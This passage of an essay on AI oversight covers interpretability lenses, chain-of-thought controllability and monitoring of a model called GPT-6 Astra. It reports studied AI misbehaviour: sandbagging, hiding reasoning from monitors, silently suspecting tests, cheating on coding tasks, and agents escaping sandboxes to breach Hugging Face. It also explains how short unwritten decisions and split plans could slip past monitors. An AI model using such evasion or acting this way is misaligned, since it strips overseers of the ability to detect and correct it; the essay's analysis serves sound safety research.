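Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. One finds a direction for each of about 12,700 common words by averaging the model's activations just before it would output that word. On questions whose hidden step was one to four tokens long, it worked about equally well regardless of length, while the original lens got much worse as the word got longer. But it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the hidden step, as the tuned lens does. The other extension trains two additional models to describe an activation in short phrases. For a piece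 of faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug and not just its topic. The phrases account for 31% of the variance after an adjustment that gives all directions equal weight. This method takes far more computation than the lens, which needs only a single matrix multiplication.

### The neuroscientists' reading

The J-space was inspired by a theory of consciousness in which the brain has many separate, specialised processes and a small shared workspace. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all of these processes, and to speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, comment on the Anthropic paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They call the finding a landmark in consciousness research and consider it an important step for interpretability, whatever it implies about consciousness.

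Dehaene and Naccache also describe differences from the brain, whose workspace sustains its own activity through loops. A transformer has no such loops within a forward pass, although its successive layers and tokens may serve some of the same functions. Human working memory holds perhaps three or four items, compared with about 25 active patterns in the J-space, but they suspect that many of the 25 describe the same idea. Later tests by Anthropic support this suspicion. When Claude read a long list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at once, and just one or two at any single layer.

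A workspace this small is convenient for overseers because they have less to read, but it is unclear how Astra can silently solve problems that take a person half an hour. Astra might have a larger workspace, pass through more states in one forward pass, or do more of the work automatically. The lens would be least useful in the last case.

Dehaene and Naccache also note that people often give sincere but false accounts of how they reached a decision. Similarly, earlier work at Anthropic found that a language model's explanation of how it adds numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. Dehaene and Naccache think the J-space may have a similar limitation, though they say there is not yet enough evidence. Since the lens looks for content that a model could report, it may miss some of what the model's own reports miss.

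### Other models and other kinds of silence

Anthropic built the lens and tested it mainly on its own models, so outside tests are valuable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

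In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied a harder case for text monitors, in which the model computes over meaningless filler and the monitor has only that filler to read. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with rows of dots or numbers placed between a question and its answer. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%.

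To recover the hidden values, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and every filler position. They subtracted the average result over many examples to remove noise from the formatting, combined the scores across positions, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which picked the likely intermediate values. The method required no training or answer key, and it recovered 82% to 94% of the values, depending on the task and model. Without the second model, the right value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of examples. The researchers also removed the right values from the list and confirmed that the second model had been choosing from the list rather than solving the problem itself.

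The readings also showed why DeepSeek made some mistakes. When it was asked to add the atomic numbers of two elements and got the answer wrong, its activations often contained both numbers but not their sum, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

This is strong evidence that silent reasoning can be readable, but the tasks made it easier to read because each had one or two intermediate values that the researchers could name in advance, and most were single tokens. A competition mathematics problem may involve choosing a substitution or noticing a symmetry, and nobody has a list of right answers for such steps. The Jacobian lens performed within two points of the simpler logit lens, so this test does not show that newer tools let people read a model's reasoning on a wider range of problems.

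Looped models pose another difficulty, because the same layers do different work on each pass. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives some promising examples. The Jacobian lens gave "football" a probability of 0.50 on the third pass of a small model called Ouro, at the words "describe the atmosphere at a big", while the logit lens gave it 0.02. Another looped model, Huginn, produced "excitement" with a probability of 0.88 on its fifteenth pass. These are individual readings from small research models, and they don't show how often the lens fails.

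When a tool finds no reasoning, it may have missed the reasoning or there may have been none. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines a chess model that reasons in latent thoughts, which are activations that take the place of written steps. The researchers first checked that the Jacobian lens could recover real content from ordinary written chess reasoning. The lens showed the same pattern in the latent thoughts whatever was on the board. When the researchers replaced the thoughts, the model still made legal moves almost as reliably. Together, these results suggest that the thoughts carried little information about the position. If replacing them had ruined the model's play, the same lens result would have meant that the lens was missing something important.

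### Sparse autoencoders and the remainder

All of these lenses depend on the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of patterns, called features, from a large sample of activations. It rewrites each activation as

h = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each a is its strength. Training keeps the remainder e small while pushing nearly all the strengths to zero, so that only a few features are active at once. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature to work out what it means. A feature can stand for something with no one-word name, such as a type of security flaw.

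Two results from 2024 showed the method's promise and its main weakness. Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and it accounted for at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. With this replacement, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the part the autoencoder missed evidently contained a good deal that GPT-4 used.

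Later work makes it less likely that larger autoencoders alone will solve this. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a simple linear rule could predict about half of the remainder from the original activation. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. The same year, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced part of a language model's network with a related kind of readable feature. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original model in about half of cases.

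By 2026, the autoencoders and the lens each seemed to give an incomplete picture of a different part of a model's internal states. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features line up with the J-space, and that most of the others concern grammar and bookkeeping. The number of features or the variance explained can therefore rise a great deal without showing researchers anything new about a model's multi-step reasoning. But in some layers, the features most closely aligned with the J-space had stronger effects on the next stage of the network than the lens's own vectors did. The researchers take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the workspace, and that the best autoencoder features may come closer to it.

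### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, conjectured that as models improve, they become harder to read, then easier, and then possibly harder again. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder because their half-formed concepts don't correspond to anything a person would recognise. As models approach human ability, their concepts become crisper and the models become easier to read. Past that point, they may become harder to read again as they develop concepts that people do not have.

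Nanda doubts that the dip in the middle exists in language models. He may be right, because these models learn from human writing from the start, so even a weak one may organise its knowledge around human words. Olah's idea grew out of work on image models, which don't learn from human writing in this way.

The evidence from 2026 fits the recovery better than a continuing decline. In Anthropic's tests, larger models were generally better at holding a requested concept in the J-space while doing something else, and swaps worked at least as well on them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the J-spaces of language and vision models approximately match after one is rotated, as one would expect if capable systems settle on similar concepts. However, all these results come from the part of the curve where readability would be good anyway, so we can infer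 little from them about the last part, where models overtake people.

A lens that produces words from the vocabulary is also poorly suited to detecting that last decline. If a model used a concept that people lack, the lens would still print the nearest available tokens, which might look like noise or form a plausible list that misses the concept. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readings already make no sense to them, and they cannot tell which are noise and which contain something they fail to recognise.

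### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, so chess offers a way to study systems more capable than people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people and then teach them to four leading grandmasters.

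Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line of play it preferred with those along a line it rejected. They looked for a direction v, with as few active components as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for the activations z⁺ from the preferred line and z⁻ from the rejected one. Such a direction represents something that AlphaZero's better plans have in common.

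Many candidate concepts were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions and then choose better moves in new ones. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than those of strong human players, since one that fit both equally well was probably not new.

The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for those puzzles, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set, by 6 to 42 percentage points. People can therefore learn some of the concepts a superhuman system has developed, even when nobody can name them.

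The study was small. Each grandmaster solved only about a dozen puzzles per round, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the style of the puzzles, or from a second set that happened to be easier. The first filter also removed concepts that a weaker network could not learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's ideas humans cannot learn.

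Chess moves are also unusually easy to check. A player who doesn't understand a move can play out the rest of the game and see who wins, but an overseer who doesn't understand why a model chose a certain design for a power grid can't test the choice that way. And if it takes one of the world's best players and a set of hand-picked examples to learn a single concept, people can't learn new ones as fast as a monitor has to work. The results are more encouraging for investigations that can take weeks, or for using capable models to interpret another model for people.

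### Measuring whether tools fall behind

Researchers can tell whether a tool is keeping up by measuring the fraction of causally important unwritten reasoning steps it recovers, using the same method on increasingly capable models. A step counts as recovered if the tool identifies it without being given a target and if changing the step changes the model's answer in the expected way. The number of features a tool finds and the variance it explains can't show whether it is keeping up.

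Recovering a constant fraction of a model's silent steps would not be enough if models took more of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool has a 90% chance of recovering each step, independently of the others.

| Silent steps in the task | Chance of recovering each step | Average steps missed | Chance of recovering all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 0.4 | 66% |
| 12 | 90% | 1.2 | 28% |
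| 12 | 96.5% | 0.4 | 65% |

When the model triples its silent steps, the tool has to cut its rate of missed steps by about two thirds for people to follow the same share of silent calculations from start to finish. If the tool kept catching 90% of steps, it would score just as well in every published evaluation, but that share would fall by more than half.

Researchers could also delete everything the tool can name and see how many problems the model still solves silently, compared with deleting random patterns of the same size. In Sonnet 4.5, this deletion reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, so the lens was missing little of it. If a stronger model kept half of its silent accuracy after the same deletion, the tool would be missing steps sufficient to reach the answer.

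Such a test would need two kinds of problems. Some should have known intermediate results, as in the filler experiments, so that researchers can check the tool's readings. Others should be at the limit of what each model can do without writing out its steps, because stronger models would solve a fixed set of easy questions automatically, and the steps could drop out of the J-space for that reason alone. Anthropic could run the test on its models from Haiku 4.5 to the Mythos class. OpenAI could run it on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, where a fall in the fraction of steps recovered would mean that people were becoming less able to read steps in the activations while those steps were also disappearing from the text.

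## Which decisions can be made in the unreadable part

A tool could recover 96% of a model's silent steps and still miss a decision to cheat in the other 4%. For oversight, how much of the reasoning is unreadable therefore matters less than what the model can decide there. That depends on how many steps a decision takes and how well the model controls what it writes.

### Short decisions leave the text first

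The hypothetical model writes down a result after every k steps. Suppose it makes a decision that takes m consecutive steps and is equally likely to start at any point between two written results. If m is at least k, the model must write down a result after at least one of those steps, so some part of the decision reaches the text. If m is smaller than k, the chance that the whole decision fits between two written results is 1 − m/k.

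If the model writes down a result every three steps, a four-step decision always includes at least one written result. If it writes one every six steps, a four-step decision includes no written result when it starts on the first or second step after the last one, which is two of the six possible starting points. The table gives the chance that none of a decision's steps appear in the text.

| Steps in the decision (m) | Model writes every 3 steps | Every 6 steps | Every 12 steps |
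|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row equals the unwritten share of steps. When k rises from 3 to 6, that share rises only from 67% to 83%, but a four-step decision, which always leaves a trace at k = 3, leaves none a third of the time at k = 6. An eight-step plan leaves a trace at both values.

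Several decisions that matter to overseers probably take only a few steps of reasoning. A model might conclude that it is in a test because a company's name looks invented and someone has left a password in plain sight. It might decide not to try hard because a high score would lead to retraining that conflicts with its goals. Keeping quiet about a doubt takes even less reasoning, since the model only has to leave out a sentence. Copying files to an outside server without permission usually takes many more steps, because the model has to find the files, get access, choose a route and deal with whatever goes wrong. Astra can follow ten look-ups without writing anything, so it may already be able to make the shorter decisions that way, although nobody has counted the steps they take.

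Some short decisions show up in the model's actions even if its readable reasoning doesn't reveal them. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch many highly destructive ones. Deliberately poor work is harder to catch because it can look like an honest mistake or a lack of ability. Overseers are therefore most likely to miss short decisions that lead to ordinary-looking behaviour, such as trying less hard or not mentioning a doubt. These decisions can have large effects. For example, an agent could silently decide to do mediocre work on a safety experiment, then write out eight hours of sensible reasoning about the experiment.

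### How well models control what they write

The table assumes that a decision falls at a random place between written results. A model that could choose when to write and what to leave out could keep every decision shorter than k out of the text, which would raise the figure for a four-step decision from 33% to 100%. The usual measure of this kind of skill is controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought.

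In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* scored 13 reasoning models on a test of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid a certain keyword, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The share of chains of thought that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the models. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so they evidently understood it.

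Reinforcement learning reduced control, in one case steeply. The control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI found these results reassuring but said it did not know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

By September, compliance had risen sharply. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied with 1.7% of instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol with 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra with 60.9%. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because long ones are harder to control and Astra tends to write less. These figures come only from question-answering tasks, so they can't be compared directly with March's maximum of 15.4%. But the increase from Sol to Astra appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight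 kinds of instruction.

In one example, the models had to alternate capital and small letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to follow the instruction, then failed. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of prose. Astra wrote a short solution in alternating letters from the first word.

AISI also found a rise in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. The two sets of scores differ so much that an overseer can't use either to judge how much control Astra has in general. Both organisations found that control weakens as the reasoning gets longer. If a slip were equally likely at every point, a model that complies 60.9% of the time over 1,000 tokens would comply 0.7% of the time over 10,000. The true figure is probably higher, because some instructions are much easier to follow than others. Long plans should still be harder to keep out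 of the text than short decisions.

The March study suggested that more reinforcement learning would help overseers by reducing models' control over their chains of thought. But Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, so developers can no longer count on this. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Claude models had much more control than OpenAI's models before Astra, and suggests that Anthropic may have caused this by accidentally training on their chains of thought. If he is right, models can acquire control in more than one way, and developers could avoid at least one of them.

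An overall score also combines skills that affect monitoring differently. Adding a marker to every sentence removes nothing the monitor needs, while leaving out a specified word is much closer to leaving out a motive. *The First Few Tokens Matter* tests these kinds of control separately. Across the models it compares, greater control over omissions can go with lower monitorability, while greater control over style or additions mostly goes with higher monitorability. Astra's alternating letters are therefore less worrying in themselves than its ability to avoid a topic. OpenAI acknowledged in March that its test covers only a narrow set of these skills, so the scores could overstate or understate control in general.

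### Is the risk confined to tasks that need little reasoning?

In OpenAI's adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, and it did so more successfully than Sol. It was hardest to catch when it underperformed on purpose.

However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs in a code that looks like ordinary text, so it infers that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks". A harmful task that takes more than k steps, as k is used in the table, should therefore leave a trace in the readable reasoning.

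Mowshowitz objects that innocent-looking notes can still help with a bad plan, so the trace may not reveal anything. Suppose a harmful plan takes 40 steps. Thirty-two of them would look normal in an honest job, and the other eight, which would reveal the plan, come in two separate runs of four. The model can write down all 32 ordinary steps and leave each run of four unwritten, which is possible at k = 6 if it controls when it writes. To evade detection, the model therefore only has to complete the longest run of revealing steps without writing, and that run may be far shorter than the plan.

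How much this weakens OpenAI's inference depends on whether the hardest thinking in a task is incriminating. The inference is fairly convincing when a model has to get past an unfamiliar safeguard, because the hard thinking is itself incriminating and each surprise requires more of it. It is not convincing when a model is slipping a flaw into a large program, because nearly all the hard work is ordinary programming, which the model can write out in full.

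The inference also assumes that when a model needs its written reasoning, a monitor can learn from that reasoning what the model is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) gives counterexamples from four open models in the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. In earlier demonstrations of failed monitoring, the models could have reached their answers without a chain of thought, so the text might have been a justification added afterwards. In the new experiments, the models needed the text to get the answer, and monitoring still failed. An overseer therefore can't assume reasoning is informative just because the model depends on it. The failures don't show that Astra can hide a plan, and the models tested are much weaker than Astra.

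In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Mowshowitz also considers OpenAI's claim about hidden codes unjustified. A model that fails such a test may be unable to reason in a hidden code, or it may not have settled on one. Astra can already follow arbitrary rules about the form of its text. To use them for secret reasoning, it would also need a code that it could read back later without having written down the key. OpenAI's result is good evidence that Astra could not do this in September 2026, but much weaker evidence about a successor, especially if training happens to reward that model for hiding things.

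### Suspecting a test without writing it down

The short silent judgement that researchers have studied most is whether the model is being tested. This judgement affects how overseers should interpret everything else they measure, because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Astra writes that it suspects it is being tested more often than earlier models do, even though it writes less overall. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned being in a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

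To check whether Astra behaved better in the simulation because it suspected a test, OpenAI left out every task on which either model had written about being in a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. But this check would miss any suspicion that the models did not write down.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders provide some evidence about what Claude leaves unwritten. In one safety test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs where Claude did not blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, the tool's output included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test without writing it down 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of the problems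 in SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark. In real conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, the figure was below 1%.

Nobody can check these percentages against what the model believes. The tool consists of two copies of the model, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but does not directly require them to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool detected suspicion less often when test prompts were rewritten to be more realistic, as it should if its readings track suspicion. This supports the general finding that models can suspect they are being tested without writing it down, but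 not the exact figures of 16% and 26%.

Another method, which takes fewer resources, is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen test example above a randomly chosen example of ordinary use. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes scored above 0.7 on each of six models, while more than 93.9% of the samples contained no written sign that the model recognised a test. A random probe scored lower, so the separation was not a general property of the activations. The trained probes might still have detected some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as how neatly the tasks were set out, which a model can represent without concluding that it is being tested.

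*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tests how well ten probes predict when a model built for such research will produce a particular marker. The best probe had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks, which means that, given one case with the marker and one without, it would rank them correctly about two times in three. Another probe scored 0.931 on one benchmark but below chance on a second, so an overseer who trusted it because of the first result would have been misled on the second.

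A model's unwritten suspicion that a scenario is fake matters to overseers only if it changes what the model does, and two experiments suggest that it can. Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude's J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and that deleting those patterns could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. In those cases, the model had behaved well partly because of a judgement that it need not have written down.

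In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, which are optional labels for the kinds of data in a Python program, more often in situations that looked like tests. They then resampled the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of testing in it. Their main model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0%, and a smaller model did so by 65.3%. Because the researchers trained this habit into the models, the experiment does not show how common such habits are. It does show that a model can behave differently in tests even when its reasoning contains no detectable mention of them. Training a model to stop mentioning tests might therefore remove the mentions without making its test results more reliable.

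### Omission and concealment

A model may leave a step out of its text because it did not need to write it (omission) or because writing it would have revealed something (concealment). A monitor may see the same text in both cases. A model that omits steps will probably reveal them when it has to write more or when someone asks, but one that conceals them may respond to closer monitoring by hiding more.

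Most of the evidence on Astra's ordinary behaviour suggests that its chains of thought leave things out. OpenAI attributes the drop in monitorability mainly to shorter and less informative chains of thought. The gap in monitorability between Astra and Sol largely closed on three of OpenAI's tests when both models wrote long chains of thought of similar length. These tests covered sabotage, impossible coding tasks and health questions with missing evidence. The gap remained on destructive actions and on health questions where the prompt included a patient's opinion.

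A remaining gap does not necessarily mean concealment. A patient's opinion might change how often Astra gives a certain answer without Astra being able to report the influence, just as people are often unaware of what swayed them. Wording can also be ambiguous. When Astra cheated on impossible coding tasks, it often described the workaround as normal modular programming, whereas Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not think Astra's wording was necessarily deliberate, but considers it consistent with more motivated reasoning.

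Some evidence also points to concealment. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra about a monitor made it write much less while it misbehaved, although in another test telling it made no clear difference. Mowshowitz takes the shortening as strong evidence that Astra knows when it is doing something wrong. Astra might instead have learned from its training data that models write less when someone is watching, and have had no particular aim in this case. Anthropic has more direct evidence from a training task on which Claude Mythos Preview cheated, where the autoencoder's output indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The tool's output is sometimes fabricated, so a single case like this needs support from other methods.

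Researchers could distinguish omission from concealment by changing one thing at a time.

| Comparison | If the model only omits | If the model conceals |
|---|---|---|
| The same misbehaviour with and without notice of a monitor | The text reveals about as much | The text reveals less with the notice |
| Harmless and incriminating steps of equal difficulty | Both are missing about equally often | Incriminating steps are missing more often |
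| Short and long chains of thought | Missing steps return in longer text | Incriminating steps stay missing |
| Activations with and without the patterns for being watched | The text stays the same | Missing steps return when researchers delete the patterns |

The second comparison needs many runs of the same task. If a four-step decision has a one-in-three chance of staying out of the text by accident, it has about a one in 59,000 chance of staying out of all ten of ten independent runs. If harmless decisions of the same length appeared in most of the runs and the incriminating one appeared in none, accident would be a very poor explanation. The researchers would have to match the steps carefully, since a model may leave out a motive only because stating it does not help with the task.

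The first comparison is the easiest to run, but it works only if the model does not already assume it is being monitored. Mowshowitz expects OpenAI's next major model to assume this by default. If it does, adding a notice of monitoring will change nothing, and the comparison will not distinguish a model that always conceals from one that only omits. Researchers would then have to rely on matched steps and changes to the activations, which are harder to do well.

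## What an unreadable share means for oversight

People who oversee an AI model test it before release, watch it while it is in use, and investigate when something goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) examines all three jobs for AISI, based on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit groups and universities. It came out in May, before Astra, and is the source of the institute's warning about eroding foundations.

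Taylor and colleagues found that existing oversight methods mostly worked, but only because of properties that models could lose, such as reasoning in text, storing memories in words, and having limited ability to game tests. The report identifies more than twenty ways in which such properties could degrade. None is certain, but together they make a decline in oversight likely unless developers act, and newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for it. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, developers do not routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed. These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, such as whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

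### Testing before release

If a model solves a problem in a capability test, it has the ability, whether or not it wrote down its reasoning. Failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to solve the problem or may have failed on purpose. A readable chain of thought helps testers tell which happened.

OpenAI tested whether reading the chain of thought still helps catch Astra underperforming on purpose. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. On a software engineering test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. Astra did not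 hide its reasoning on the knowledge test when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor, so the results show that Astra can hide its reasoning when told to avoid detection, but not that it usually does.

Other tests measure what a model tends to do. Without written reasoning, testers can still see whether it broke a rule, but they may not learn why. AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500. In a subset of runs likely to lead to such attacks, Astra always considered in its chain of thought what was in scope, and it often went ahead anyway. Without that reasoning, testers might have concluded from the run counts that Astra had simply not known the limits. Astra also frequently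 considered whether the environment was simulated. AISI does not know how much that influenced its actions, and without the written reasoning might not have known to consider the question.

### Half as many flags

Astra's result on internal coding tasks is much harder to interpret. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation fixed, had each model produce a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at level 3 and Astra 34 times, and it flagged neither at level 4.

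If the two models had the same chance of a flag on each task, so uneven a split would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Leaving false alarms aside,

flags = N × m × d

where N is the number of tasks, m is the share with serious misconduct, and d is the share of that misconduct the monitor catches. N was the same for both models, so

(m for Astra / m for Sol) × (d for Astra / d for Sol) = 34/73 ≈ 0.47

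If the amount of misconduct (m) stays the same and the share the monitor catches (d) halves, the number of flags also halves. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misconduct, Sol had about 91 cases. Astra would also have had about 91 if the monitor caught 37% of its cases. If the monitor caught only 25%, Astra would have had 136 cases, about 50% more than Sol, even though it received fewer than half as many flags.

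OpenAI says it judged misalignment in this simulation from the chain of thought, which had become less informative in Astra. The milder flags also give some reason for concern. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty fell, and a monitor can often recognise these only if it knows what the model believed. Flags for searching for credentials, which a monitor can see in the actions, rose. But flags for moving data out without permission, which is also visible in the actions, fell, so the pattern is not consistent.

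False alarms could also explain part of the difference. In another of OpenAI's tests, the monitor sometimes flagged Sol's honest work because Sol's reasoning mentioned temporary workarounds that Sol later reversed. If that happened in the simulation, Sol's 73 flags overstate its misconduct.

The best evidence that Astra behaves better comes from tests that mostly concern what the models did.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
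|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a blocked action | 5% | 0% |
| Carried on despite a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Caused harm in simulated office work, without extra instructions about when to ask permission | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data labels in Apollo Research's test | 36% | 0.17% |

Shorter reasoning could not easily produce gaps this large, so Astra probably does behave better than Sol in situations like these. Whether the improvement extends to ordinary work is less clear. Astra may have suspected a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and OpenAI cautions that a zero in one test does not show that the model will respect every limit elsewhere. Sol is also a low standard for comparison, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reported that the model went beyond what users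 intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

OpenAI could tell the explanations apart by having a monitor that sees only actions check the same tasks. In its tests without any pressure to hide, such monitors did better on average with Astra than with Sol. If the action-only monitor's flags also fell by half, a loss of written reasoning could not explain the drop, because that monitor never sees any.

It could also use a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose a monitor that reads only reasoning flags 30 cases, one that reads only actions flags 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The first monitor caught half of the cases that the second one caught, so it probably caught about half of all cases, which makes the total about 60. This assumes that the two monitors miss cases independently. But both are likely to catch blatant misconduct, so the true total is likely to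 be higher.

Having people review randomly chosen tasks would be expensive because serious misconduct is rare. At Sol's flag rate, 1,000 such tasks would contain one or two serious cases. OpenAI has measured detection more directly by instructing Astra to commit sabotage and counting how often monitors detected it. This test is useful, but a model that secretly commits sabotage on instruction may behave very differently from one that goes too far in trying to finish a task, which OpenAI considers the usual problem in coding.

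### Watching during use

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of Sol and a more persistent internal research model. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Until then, it had mainly monitored the chains of thought of employees' coding agents, not those of agents in research tests. According to OpenAI's incident report, the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

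This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One agent that found the others' unauthorised message board wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning. But the claim comes from OpenAI, and checking it was not part of the outside investigators' task.

An alert also has to lead to action. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that being able to detect misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions of them.

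At Astra's rates in the coding simulation, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags and 136,000 milder ones. OpenAI warns that its internal results do not transfer directly to outside use, but even a much lower rate would leave staff with many flags to check. After the incident, OpenAI told its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. This will stop some legitimate work, and staff will be more tempted to ignore a monitor the more false alarms it raises.

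Overseers might get less warning from Astra than they got from the agents in July. When OpenAI ordered Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. Once the prompt mentioned the monitor, detection fell substantially, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning efforts included no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught every successful attack. Overseers would therefore probably still be able to detect an attack as conspicuous as the one on Hugging Face, but have less time to prevent it.

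### Investigating afterwards

After the breach, two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand transcripts with the raw reasoning.

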